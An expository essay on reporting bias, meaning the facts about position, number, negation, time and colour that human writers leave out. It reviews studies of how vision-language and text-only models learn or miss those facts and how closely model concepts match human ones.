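The team then tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. They gave each model a picture and asked for the right caption or, in some of the counting tests, the right number. The OpenCLIP models in the table learned from LAION alone, by matching images to their captions. Molmo generates text, and its developers asked caption writers to mention positions and counts. OpenAI has not published the training data of o1. People answered every kind of question correctly.

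| | True share of LAION-2B captions | Five OpenCLIP models | Molmo 7B-D | OpenAI's o1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.1% | 26.0–30.6% | 87.6% | 97.6% | 25.0% |
| Counting | 1.7% | 43.4–64.1% | 83.8% | 88.2% | 11.1% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 11.5–13.2% | 41.3% | 64.7% | 25.0% |
| Temporal | 0.2% | 52.0–59.0% | 80.5% | 97.0% | 50.0% |

OpenCLIP did best, relative to guessing, on the kind of information that appears most often in its training captions. It did worse than guessing on negation because of how the test works. Each picture came with four captions of the form "a photo of a cup that is not red", and three of them were false because the object had the property they negated. A model that ignores "not" will choose one of those three, since they name what is in the picture. Kamath and colleagues confirmed that the models' scores were almost exactly what they would be if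 the models ignored "not" completely.

### What more data did and did not improve

To find out whether scale would fill the gaps, the team tested 32 OpenCLIP models that varied in size, number of captions available for training (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion) and number of examples seen during training (3, 13 or 34 billion). Errors on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects, fell steeply with scale, but errors on spatial and temporal questions did not. Counting improved so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Negation barely improved, and its error rate stayed near 87%.

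Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the captions, since people describe images the same way however many captions a developer collects. The proportions do stay the same, but the absolute numbers grow. One in a thousand of two billion captions is about two million with spatial information, surely enough to teach a capable learner the difference between left and right. So the training data still contains these facts, but they have very little weight in training.

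OpenCLIP's training reduces that weight further. The model only has to pick out an image's caption from a batch. If just one caption in the batch mentions a cat and a dog, those two words are normally enough to identify the picture, and the model can ignore "left of" without penalty. The paper makes this point in its appendix. A model trained on next-token prediction has to assign a probability to "left" whenever the word comes up. The flat curves are therefore good evidence about models that match images with captions, but much weaker evidence about models that write text.

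Captions from other languages did not fill the gaps either. Kamath and colleagues tested an OpenCLIP model whose developers had added captions translated into English. Scores fell from 30.6% to 27.4% on spatial questions, from 58.5% to 51.5% on temporal ones, and from 43.4% to 23.3% on counting. The score on negation rose from 11.5% to 15.5%, still below guessing. The team concludes that speakers of all languages omit these things. That may be right, but if the omission were the only factor, we would expect scores to stay the same, and counting fell by 20 points. Something else must have differed between the two models, so the comparison is a poor test of what speakers of other languages write.

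### Asking for what is missing

The most informative part of the paper is a small experiment. Kamath and colleagues paid people to describe 100 photographs from COCO, a widely used collection of captioned images, under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from COCO itself, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, which is part of Molmo's training data. The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions ask for counts and positions. The team wrote the fourth set, which asks for all four kinds of information. Each caption had to be at least eight words long, with no upper limit.

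| Captions out of 100 that contain | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | PixMo | Kamath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial information | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| A count | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| A negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Temporal information | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

When writers were asked for negation, the number of captions that included it rose from 2 to 52, and the number with temporal information rose from 2 to 44. The photographs and the language were the same, and only the question had changed. If people left out negation because it is hard to put into words, asking for it would have made little difference.

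The COCO instructions tell writers not to describe what might have happened in the past or future, so they are an unfair baseline for temporal information. But temporal information was just as rare under the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions, and it is also rare in LAION, whose caption writers had no instructions.

When people were asked to write longer captions, they added more of the kinds of information they were already inclined to give. To test whether limited patience explained the missing facts, the team asked for at least 50 words on each of 50 photographs, again under the COCO instructions. The shares of captions with spatial information and with counts roughly doubled, to 20% and 50%, but none of the 50 captions contained a negation.

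Effort still matters to some extent. Even when asked to include them, writers left negation out of 48 captions and time out of 56. The team's instructions also produced fewer captions with spatial information than PixMo's did, perhaps because people given four requests did not try to meet all of them each time. The writer's purpose seems to be the main cause of the omissions, and the effort of looking, counting and phrasing a secondary one.

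This directly supports the premise that a corpus reflects what its writers cared about. It supports the weaker reading of "inherit", in which human interests select among the available distinctions, because someone who starts writing "to the left of" when asked does not need a new concept of left.

The experiment does not show that better captions produce better models, because the team could not afford to collect enough of them to find out. As a partial substitute, they further trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, a small improvement over the 50.7% it reached after training on the same amount of its usual data.

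### Where the models of 2026 stand

The title of Kamath and colleagues' paper claims more than their evidence supports. By 2024, several models with undisclosed training data had nearly solved the spatial test, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash (98.5%) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (95.4%). The team suspects that careful data collection made the difference. It may have, but nobody outside the companies can separate its effect from that of scale.

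The newest models do well on harder tests than that one. On questions about which objects in a scene are closer together or further left, *FlowBench* (2026) reports scores of 94.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 89.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. People scored 87.2%, though on a different subset of the questions. According to the paper, its tests cannot show whether scale, data or something else is responsible. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores 94.0% on the *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which includes spatial judgments among other tasks and was made by Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision tools.

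How accurately models count objects depends heavily on the pictures. In Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scores 92.8% and Gemini 4 Neon 92.3%. But *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 gave the exact number for 74% of one set of photographs and only 24% of another, where its answers were off by seven objects on average. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) describes a model built for visual perception that counts correctly in about 90% of natural images and 40% of scenes with a mixture of similar objects.

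Models do worst when they have to look at a picture repeatedly. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 17 kinds of task that require this, several of which involve counting. GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models, solved 10.6%, while people solved 96.1%.

It is hard to know how much of this comes from what writers leave out. *CountVideoBench* (2026) attributes weak counting to image encoders, the parts of a model that process pictures, because the captions they learn from almost never teach number. It also cites a finding that one such encoder's counts cluster around a few common values. We would expect this if models had picked up people's habit of counting to two or three and then writing "several". But large groups are also harder to count, and Kamath and colleagues noticed that photographs rarely contain more than two of anything, so large numbers may have been missing from the pictures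 before anyone wrote a caption. Some of the remaining errors probably have nothing to do with captions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models on visual puzzles and found that 53% came from misperceiving something visible in the picture.

Models have been slowest to improve on negation. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, o1 scored highest, at 64.7%, while GPT-4o got 22.2%, slightly worse than guessing, despite scoring above 90% on everything else. *HANCLIP* (2026) cites a benchmark on which many models perform near chance when a query contains a negation, and *Negation Through Affirmation* (November 2026) proposes another remedy. Both papers mostly concern CLIP and its relatives, so they are weak evidence about GPT-6 or Gemini 4. The leading models improved quickly on spatial questions, so they may no longer fail at negation.

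Evidence since 2024 suggests that when people omit facts from ordinary captions, models learn those facts more slowly but aren't permanently prevented from learning them. Developers can collect captions that answer other questions, and models can learn from other kinds of text. Position, number and absence are also easy cases, because people have words for them and use those words whenever they have a reason to.

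### What everyone skips and what only some people skip

People describing a picture leave out most of what is in it. *Some Objects Are More Equal Than Others* (2008) notes that photographs of everyday scenes contain dozens of recognizable objects. In a more recent collection, the English captions for an image name fewer than three objects on average. People's choices are fairly systematic. In *Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images*, Berg and colleagues (2012) measured an object's importance by whether people mentioned it. They related importance to the object's size, position and type, and to how usual it is in such a scene, and built models that use these factors to predict what people will describe.

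If different groups of people skipped different things, a corpus with enough kinds of writer would fill in many of the gaps. In *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) found some evidence for this. They compared captions of the same 3,600 images in English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, after translating them all into English. Sets of captions that mixed three languages mentioned 46.0% more objects, 66.1% more relations between objects and 66.8% more attributes than sets in a single language. On average, two languages had 63.1% of objects and 39.5% of relations in common. When Ye and colleagues trained a model further on captions from one language, it did best at matching new captions from that language, so models pick up a particular group's writing habits.

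This may be consistent with Kamath and colleagues' result that translated captions did not help with spatial questions, although the two appear to conflict. Ye and colleagues' relations include actions, such as a man holding a cup, as well as positions, such as a cat to the left of a dog. Pooling languages could add many actions but hardly any positions.

The figures may also exaggerate the role of language. In *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, Berger and Ponti (2024) point out that only two people per language wrote the captions in this collection. A set that mixes three languages therefore also mixes more people, and two Germans might differ as much as a German and a Korean do.

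Berger and Ponti used the same images with captions in 31 languages. They recorded by hand which of 25 broad categories were visible in each image, then measured how often captions mentioned each visible category. Averaged across languages, captions mentioned animals 69% of the time, food 67% and people 66%. They mentioned bags 11% of the time, watches and clocks 9%, and jewellery 7%. The quirks of individual writers affect these averages much less because they cover 31 languages. Mention rates varied most between languages for sky, plants and mountains, which are usually in the background. Ye and colleagues had also noticed that the objects missing from English captions were often background ones.

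Berger and Ponti also compared separate English and Japanese captions for a larger set of images, with the Japanese ones written by about 2,100 people. The Japanese captions mentioned clothing about twice as often, and the English ones mentioned pens and other writing implements about twice as often. But only the English writers had been asked to leave out unimportant details, which could affect how often they mentioned clothing. In the smaller collection, where everyone had the same instructions, the Japanese captions also mentioned clothing much more often, so the difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

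Including more writers can therefore help make up for omissions of the sky and the mountains, but not much for omissions of wristwatches, which people seldom mention in any of the 31 languages. People everywhere put animals, food and other people first, which seems to reflect human interests more than the pictures, since a bag can take up as much room in a picture as a cat. Berger and Ponti also found that people writing in each of the 31 languages mentioned more things when captioning photographs taken in Japan than when captioning photographs taken in English-speaking countries. That difference must come at least partly from the pictures.

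## Can a language model work out what writers left unsaid?

If people writing in every language skip the same obvious facts, adding more writers won't supply them. A model would have to infer them from what people write about other things or from patterns in what they leave out. Colour is a convenient test because everyone who can see knows that carrots are orange, but hardly anyone mentions it. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana".

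### Colours that hardly anyone mentions

In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) paid people to rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of eleven colours. They compared the ratings with counts of phrases such as "red apple" in the digitized books, and with the predictions of 14 models trained only on text. The models, from the GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT families, completed sentences such as "Most bananas are".

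The team also divided the objects into those with one typical colour (carrots), those with a few (apples) and those that can be any colour (shirts). In the books, a colour word came directly before the name of an any-colour object about 20% of the time, but before a one-colour object only 5.6% of the time. As in the banana example, writers mention a colour less often when readers can guess it.

The models' rankings of the colours were closer to the book counts than to the human ratings. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, they scored 63 against the counts and between 40 and 43 against the ratings. Noise in the ratings may explain part of that gap, because once people have said that carrots are orange, they rank the other ten colours in a mostly random order. But the models also did badly at naming the main colour. For one-colour objects, the colour mentioned most often in the books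 was right 44% of the time, and the best family of models was right 43% of the time.

Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits what a model can learn from text alone. In their tests, OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from images and their captions, captured colour more accurately than any of the text-only models.

### What larger models did

The largest of those text-only models had about 1.5 billion parameters. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on models with up to 540 billion. (Both titles refer to a thought experiment about an octopus that knows human language only from overheard messages.) Each model had to continue a sentence such as "It is known that most carrots have the color". The table gives results for one-colour objects when the model saw five solved examples first. The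 sizes of the GPT-3 models are outside estimates.

| Model | Parameters | Right colour | Correlation with people | Correlation with book counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 19.7% | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 32.3% | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 53.5% | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 82.3% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 53.0% | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 73.2% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
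| PaLM | 540 billion | 80.8% | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The largest models were right nearly twice as often as predictions based on the book counts. As GPT-3 grew, it matched the counts more closely at first, then slightly less closely, while its agreement with people kept rising. A model that only copied which words occur side by side would not show this pattern. Increasing model size helped much more here than it did with negation in Kamath and colleagues' image-matching models.

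Without the solved examples, the largest PaLM model got 53% of the one-colour objects right instead of 81%. Liu and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the eleven colour words, so the examples can't have helped much by showing the model what an answer looks like. They may have made it clear that the question was about ordinary carrots rather than carrots that somebody would bother to describe. If so, the model already had the information, but by default it predicted what writers usually write, because that is what training rewards.

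We can't tell from these results whether the larger models inferred the colours or memorized statements of them. The book counts cover only colour words next to the object's name, so they miss longer passages, such as one in a children's book explaining that bananas are yellow. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may be better at memorizing such passages. They also suggest that a model might learn how people use the word "most", since writers seldom say that most bananas are green. In either case, the model would have learned that some sentences are better evidence about bananas than others.

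These models are now several generations old. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on blind people's knowledge, reports that GPT-4 correctly gives brown as the color of aardvarks and pink as the color of axolotls, while some smaller models still give green for bananas. The leading models of 2026 also take in images, so even a perfect score would not show what can be learned from text alone.

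### The impossible and the merely unlikely

Writers also take for granted how events usually go. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) tested whether five models released between 2018 and 2023 gave a higher probability to the more plausible of two similar sentences. When the worse sentence was impossible, as with "The laptop bought the teacher" against "The teacher bought the laptop", the models got 96% of pairs right on average. When it was only unlikely, as with "The boy tutored the nanny" against "The nanny tutored the boy", the average fell to 78%. Human ratings matched the expected order for 100% of the first set of pairs and 95% of the second.

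Reporting bias could explain the difference. Nobody writes about laptops buying teachers, so the absence of such sentences is a reliable sign that it doesn't happen. Unlikely events do happen, and people like to write about them, so they may appear in text about as often as likely ones. A model that relies on frequency would then have little basis for telling likely events from unlikely ones.

Kauf and colleagues also offer a rival explanation. The verb "buy" requires a buyer who is alive, and a model could learn this rule about the verb without knowing anything about shops. As evidence, a classifier they trained to recognize impossible events from the models' internal activity did noticeably worse on unlikely ones. But such rules can't fully explain the models' success, because the models still got 89% right on pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where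 both sentences follow the rules.

The two explanations are compatible, and the study can't show how much each contributes because it doesn't count how often the events appear in the models' training text. One of its simpler baselines approximates such a count by scoring each sentence on how strongly a large corpus associates the verb with that subject and that object. It did no better than chance on pairs like the nanny and the boy. We would expect this result if writers report likely and unlikely events about equally often, but it could also occur because the corpus rarely mentions nannies tutoring anyone.

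A sentence's probability is also a flawed measure of what a model knows, because it is a prediction about text. A model that understood both nannies and writers perfectly might still give a reasonable probability to a boy tutoring his nanny, because somebody would write that story. Four of the five models gave a higher probability to the tour guide chasing the lion than to the reverse, which may be a failure to understand lions or a fair estimate of what gets written. When the team reworded the sentences with near-synonyms ("The instructor purchased the computer"), people's ratings hardly changed (a correlation of 0.90), but the models' scores changed a lot (correlations of 0.27 to 0.56).

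Larger models did better on the unlikely events, as they had on colour. The largest model in the study, with 30 billion parameters, still did worse than people.

### How silence can reveal meaning

Merrill and colleagues' 2022 theorem about entailment shows most clearly that what people don't say can be informative. They treat the meaning of a sentence as the set of situations in which it is true. "John has at least two cats" is true if he has two or more, and "John has at least one cat" is true in those situations and also if he has exactly one. The first sentence entails the second because every situation that fits the first also fits the second.

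Merrill and colleagues begin with an unrealistically simple speaker, who picks sentences at random from all those that are true. To find the probability that such a speaker says x and then y, add up a positive amount for every situation in which both are true. To find the probability that the speaker says x twice, add up the same amounts for every situation in which x is true. The second sum includes everything in the first. The two are equal only if nothing is missing from the first, which means that y is true whenever x is. So for this speaker

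x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx)

Someone who has said that John has at least two cats is as likely to add that he has at least one as to repeat the sentence. Someone who has said that he has at least one cat is less likely to add that he has at least two than to repeat the sentence, because John might have exactly one. Anyone who had these probabilities could detect this difference without knowing what a cat is.

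Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. The theorem therefore moves on to cooperative speakers of the kind Grice described, for whom the probability of saying y after x is proportional to

exp(α · information that y adds − cost of saying y)

where α is how much the speaker cares about being informative. If x entails y, then y adds no information after x, and its probability depends only on its cost. Nobody can observe the cost directly, but there is a way around that. Saying y a second time also adds no information, so the probability of repeating y, compared with the probability of stopping, reveals what y costs. If y is exactly as unlikely after x as its cost alone would make it, x has already conveyed everything in y. This is the reasoning behind the equation between p(xy)/p(x$) and p(yy)/p(y$).

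The equation is a slightly weaker test of entailment than the 2022 paper first stated. It holds whenever one sentence entails the other, but Merrill and colleagues note in an erratum, reported in the 2024 paper, that it can also hold for rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other.

They tried the test on an artificial language with three possible situations, in which simulated cooperative speakers produced up to 10 million texts. The test distinguished pairs in which one sentence entails the other from the remaining pairs, and worked better with a simple predictive model than with raw counts of the same texts. But they doubted it would work on real language models. The test needs the probability that someone says the same sentence twice in a row, and cooperative speakers do this so rarely that training hardly penalizes a model for getting it wrong.

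### Why real text reversed the test

The doubt was partly mistaken. When Merrill and colleagues applied the test to real models in 2024, it detected entailment, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted. The reversed test also worked better on models that were better at predicting text. In one model whose training they followed, scores on three collections of sentence pairs rose sharply together after about a billion tokens. They take this as a sign that learning to predict text leads a model to represent something about meaning.

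They then looked at why people write sentences that follow from what they have just written. About 44% of the examples they examined were repetitions, often for emphasis. For example, a Yelp reviewer complains that a flat beer came with a lemon in it, and adds, "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as "Fairly disappointed in the oysters" after several sentences about what was wrong with them.

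The team tested whether the reversal occurs because people repeat themselves in case a listener missed something. They worked out how speakers who do this would behave and derived a new test, in which the first sentence appears several times so that no listener could have missed it. If this kind of repetition had caused the reversal, the new test should have worked in the original direction, but it was still reversed.

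They also propose that an explanation makes its conclusion easier to process. After three sentences about watery oysters, "disappointed" takes the reader no effort, so the writer is more willing to add it. If the reduction in effort is large enough, it outweighs the lack of new information and reverses the direction of the test. This fits the oyster review, but it doesn't explain why the original direction worked better for sentences that differ in "and" or "or". Some of the models' probability estimates may also be wrong, in which case part of the reversal doesn't come from how people write.

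### What people born blind know about colour

People who have been blind from birth also have to learn about colour from what others say. The philosopher John Locke thought that such a person could learn that marigolds are yellow but might take yellow to be a texture. Later research has found that they know much more, for example that orange is more similar to red than to blue. It is less clear how they learn what particular things look like. They might remember what sighted people have told them (testimony) or work it out from other things they know (inference).

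Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people about the appearance of common animals. In one task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind group's sorting correlated with the sighted group's at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but at only 0.35 for colour.

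Blind and sighted people differed most on colour. If blind people learned what animals look like mainly from testimony, colour should have been the easiest thing to learn, because sighted people describing their piles agreed far more on words for colours than on words for textures or shapes. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird, for example, can infer that it has wings and feathers. Blind participants treated bats as textured like mammals and shaped like birds, which makes sense for a flying mammal. This kind of inference doesn't help with colour, because closely related animals can differ, as white polar bears and brown grizzlies do. When sorting by colour, sighted people put pigs with flamingos and polar bears with swans, while the blind group's piles lacked these groupings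 and loosely followed biological kinship.

The argument assumes that people talk about what is easy to put into words. Reporting bias suggests otherwise, since people rarely have a reason to say "grey elephant" even though it is easy to say. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) replied in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*. Kauf and colleagues summarize the reply as saying that blind people's beliefs about animal colours are consistent with the inadequate information in what sighted people say. So the blind participants may have been willing to learn from testimony but received too little of it. This doesn't undermine the evidence that they infer shape and texture.

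Later studies suggest that blind people often know the general pattern without knowing the particular colour. In work that Hauptman and colleagues describe, only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while all the sighted ones did. But according to the US National Eye Institute (2021), blind people understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Knowing an object's colour also doesn't always make colour part of a person's concept of that object. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which blind people who correctly reported the colours of common objects were still less likely than sighted people to consider colour when judging how similar the objects were.

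Hauptman and colleagues tested inference more directly by asking how many colours an object has, which people almost never state. Their 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers. Having many colours helps one object in each pair serve its purpose but is useless or distracting in the other. Individual blind participants' estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted participants. Blind participants gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. One explained that "colors grab a kid's attention", whereas a sighted participant just said that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful.

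The team also gave the questions to a version of GPT-4 that they describe as trained only on text, although OpenAI has not published the details that would confirm this. Its estimates correlated with people's at about 0.5. It too gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them, and it explained that illustrations make fairy tales more engaging. It may have reasoned from the purpose of the book, as the blind participants seem to have done, or it may have read many descriptions of fairy-tale books. Hauptman and colleagues don't decide between these explanations, because a model has read far more than any person could and can rely more on memory. In any case, a plausible explanation is weak evidence of inference, because a model can learn from text how people justify their answers. For example, GPT-4 began its answer about instruction manuals with "Most I've seen", as a person might.

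### Where recovery stops

The easiest unsaid facts for a model to recover are those that most writers leave out but a few state. Most blind people agree that school buses are yellow, which they could hardly have worked out and presumably learned from others. If a model learns from trillions of words, a fact that only one writer in a million mentions can still appear many times. It is difficult for the model to give these mentions more weight than the far more numerous mentions of exceptions, but the colour results suggest that larger models became better at this.

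Other facts can be inferred from statements about something else. For example, if bats are mammals and mammals have fur, then bats probably have fur. A language model can make such inferences only if the facts are connected and it has learned how. It couldn't work out a polar bear's colour from facts about bears in general, though facts about snow and hunting might suggest it.

What writers leave out usually reveals less on its own. Writers put a colour before "shirt" much more often than before "carrot". A reader who noticed this could work out that carrots have a predictable colour, but not that the colour is orange. Similarly, many blind people know that any two bananas will probably be the same colour, but not that both will be yellow.

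Merrill and colleagues prove that a relation between the meanings of sentences, such as entailment, can be recovered from an ideal model if any two sets of meanings that disagree about the relation would give at least one text a different probability. They think this condition is so weak that any realistic speaker meets it, and conclude that ideal models fully encode all such relations. But the proof varies the meanings while holding fixed the speakers' habits, the rule that turns meanings into text. A model trained on a corpus has to learn both from the same text, and a difference in habits can hide a difference in the world, as it did with the mostly green bananas. The proof also guarantees that a method for extracting the relation exists without providing one.

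A model can't work out anything that never affected what people wrote, or anything whose effects on the text would be exactly reproduced by different writing habits. Fine detail is especially likely to be lost. The colour tests used eleven basic colour words, and Liu and colleagues point out that a model could pass them without knowing how colours lie along a spectrum. A larger model might well learn from other texts what blue Citroëns usually looked like in 1974, but it still couldn't tell whether the one Perec saw matched the taxi.

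## How closely do concepts learned from text match human ones?

A language model that can't determine whether Perec's blue Citroën matched the blue taxi might still group both with buses rather than pigeons, as a person would. Researchers have compared models with people on thousands of everyday concepts to measure how far they agree. If human writing filters what models learn, their concepts should match people's best for things people often write about, and worst for things people notice but seldom mention. A good overall match would be consistent with both natural and goal-relative concepts, so the mismatches are more informative.

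### Ways to measure a match

Nobody can observe a concept directly, so psychologists collect judgments that depend on it. They might show someone a taxi, a bus and a pigeon and ask which is the odd one out. Thousands of these choices produce a map of which things people treat as similar. Researchers can build a model's map from its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent each item. The correlation between the two maps measures representational alignment, which is how closely two systems agree on which items are similar. Models can also make the choices themselves, as in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), where each of 77 models made about 35,000. Neither method shows why a person or model treats two things as similar. A person might group taxis with buses because both carry passengers, while a model might do so because the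 two words appear in the same sentences.

Two systems can agree on which animals are birds and still disagree about which birds are good examples. Typicality ratings capture this difference, so they allow a finer comparison than category membership does. Most people rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, though the ratings probably also reflect how familiar each bird is.

Researchers can compare models with brain activity, which doesn't depend on what people say. They scan people who are looking at pictures, then fit a formula that predicts the activity at each point in the brain from a model's embeddings. If the formula works for new pictures, the embeddings contain information that the brain also responds to. But the formula can give great weight to a few useful numbers in the embeddings and ignore the rest, so a good prediction doesn't show that the model organizes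 its concepts as the brain does.

A model can match people closely on one measure and poorly on another. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models' judgments of sentences correlated fairly strongly with people's, but their judgments of which sentences were alike matched people's much less.

### From a description to a word

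Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence of a match in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave models a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. The models had learned only by next-token prediction, with no later training on human feedback, so their concepts came from the corpus. Most items were everyday objects from the THINGS database.

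LLaMA3-70B, the main model, gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time when the prompt began with one solved example and 89.5% of the time when it began with 24. The team also tried to mislead the model with an example that paired the description being tested with a meaningless label. When that was the only example, the model repeated the label. As the team added correct examples of other objects, the model increasingly gave the right word instead, so it wasn't simply copying.

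The team then tested the model's embedding of each description against human judgments. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed embedding, was a baseline.

| Comparison with people | LLaMA3-70B | FastText | Limit set by human consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of word pairs (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 | not given |
| Odd one out of three objects | 52.4% | 43.5% | 67.7% |
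| Assigning objects to categories | 90.6% | 77.9% | not given |
| Features such as animals' speed (median correlation) | 0.82 | not given | 0.95 |

The match is good but far from complete. Guessing would get a third of the odd-one-out choices right, so the model scored a little over halfway between guessing and the best score that human disagreement allows. It did worst when people had relied on colour or texture. When the team tried to reconstruct people's similarity judgments from the embeddings, the gap was also largest for colour, followed by texture and shape.

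The filter argument predicts this, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues note the parallel with people born blind. But the human participants chose by looking at pictures, while the model had only descriptions. People choosing from the words "lemon", "canary" and "lime" might also pay less attention to colour, so some of the gap may come from the test.

The embeddings also predicted brain activity in three people looking at pictures of the objects. Their predictions were best in areas that respond to particular kinds of thing, such as faces, bodies and places. In areas that handle the early stages of vision, embeddings built from human similarity judgments explained more of the activity than these did. This again fits the idea that text conveys what kind of thing an object is better than how it looks.

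The match is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. Dictionary-style descriptions are a product of the human filter, and they often begin by naming the category ("a large bird that..."), which makes the objects easier to sort. The team also acknowledges that models don't necessarily use these representations when they write ordinary text.

### Robins, penguins and compression

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) reached a less favorable conclusion in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They used three classic studies from the 1970s in which people made judgments about 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as how good an example of furniture a chair is. For each of more than 40 models, they used the k-means algorithm to group the model's embeddings of the same items, without using the human categories as input.

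The groups scored about 0.55 on average at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the human categories. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. One model that the team tracked reached 80% of its final agreement a tenth of the way through training. Broad human categories are evidently easy to learn from text. Size may matter more for other kinds of organization, since *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* reports that bigger models came closer to how people arrange concepts in knowledge bases such as Wikidata.

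Models did much worse on typicality. The team measured how close the embedding of each item, such as "robin" or "penguin", was to that of its category, such as "bird", then compared these distances with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, and even BERT reached only 0.38. Reporting bias could contribute to this, because a writer has more reason to say that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is.

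But the distance between two single-word embeddings may be a poor measure of what a model has learned. Xu, Zhang and colleagues prompted their model with descriptions and solved examples, and its embeddings captured graded differences within a category quite well, such as how fast or how large each animal is. Typicality is a different kind of gradation, but the contrast suggests that comparing single-word embeddings missed some of the detail that models had learned.

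The team's other main claim is that models compress more efficiently than people. They scored each way of grouping the items by

L = I(X; C) + β · spread

The first term is the number of bits of information that an item's group provides about the item's identity. With 32 animals in four equal groups, naming the group supplies 2 of the 5 bits needed to identify the animal. The second term is the average squared distance between each item's embedding and the centre of its group, and β, which the team set to 1, sets the weight of this term. A lower total is better because it means simple groups whose members are close together. The models' groups always scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour statistical compression, while human categories preserve detail that helps with flexible reasoning.

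That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison favors k-means. K-means reduces the spread of embeddings within each group, and that spread is one of the two terms in the score. People formed their categories without access to the embeddings, so their categories would probably score worse even if the model had captured every detail that people care about. The result shows that human categories aren't the tightest clusters in these embeddings, but not whether that is because people have goals, bodies or different information.

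### The senses and the body

If writers leave out what everyone knows from having a body, models should do worst on words' connections to sensation and movement. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 4,400 English words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. People had rated each word on seven general qualities, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine it is. They had also rated how much they experience what the word refers to through six senses (including sensations inside the body) and through actions with five parts of the body.

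The team gave four models nearly the same instructions. The models' responses included objections that they had no bodies, so the team asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. The table gives the number of dimensions on which the team found no sign that a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
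| General qualities (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The drop from the general qualities to the other two groups fits the filter argument well, because review sites are full of judgments about what is pleasant, but people rarely write about using their torso to get out of a chair. Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest this explanation, though they also propose that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

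The further drop from the senses to movement is less certain, because people agree with one another more on some dimensions than on others. When the team used the agreement among people as the benchmark, three of the four models fell further short on the senses than on movement, and GPT-4 did about equally well on both.

Taste is also a problem for a simple version of the argument. People often write about food, yet taste was the sense on which GPT-3.5 and PaLM, the two models trained only on text, fell furthest short. This may be because people agree that most words have nothing to do with taste, so a model that links every word slightly to taste differs noticeably from them.

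GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were mostly on dimensions closely connected with vision, and the strength of that connection accounted for about 70% of the variation in those gains. For Gemini's gains over PaLM, the figure was only 26%. Images probably helped, but the models in each pair also differed in other ways, so we can't say how much.

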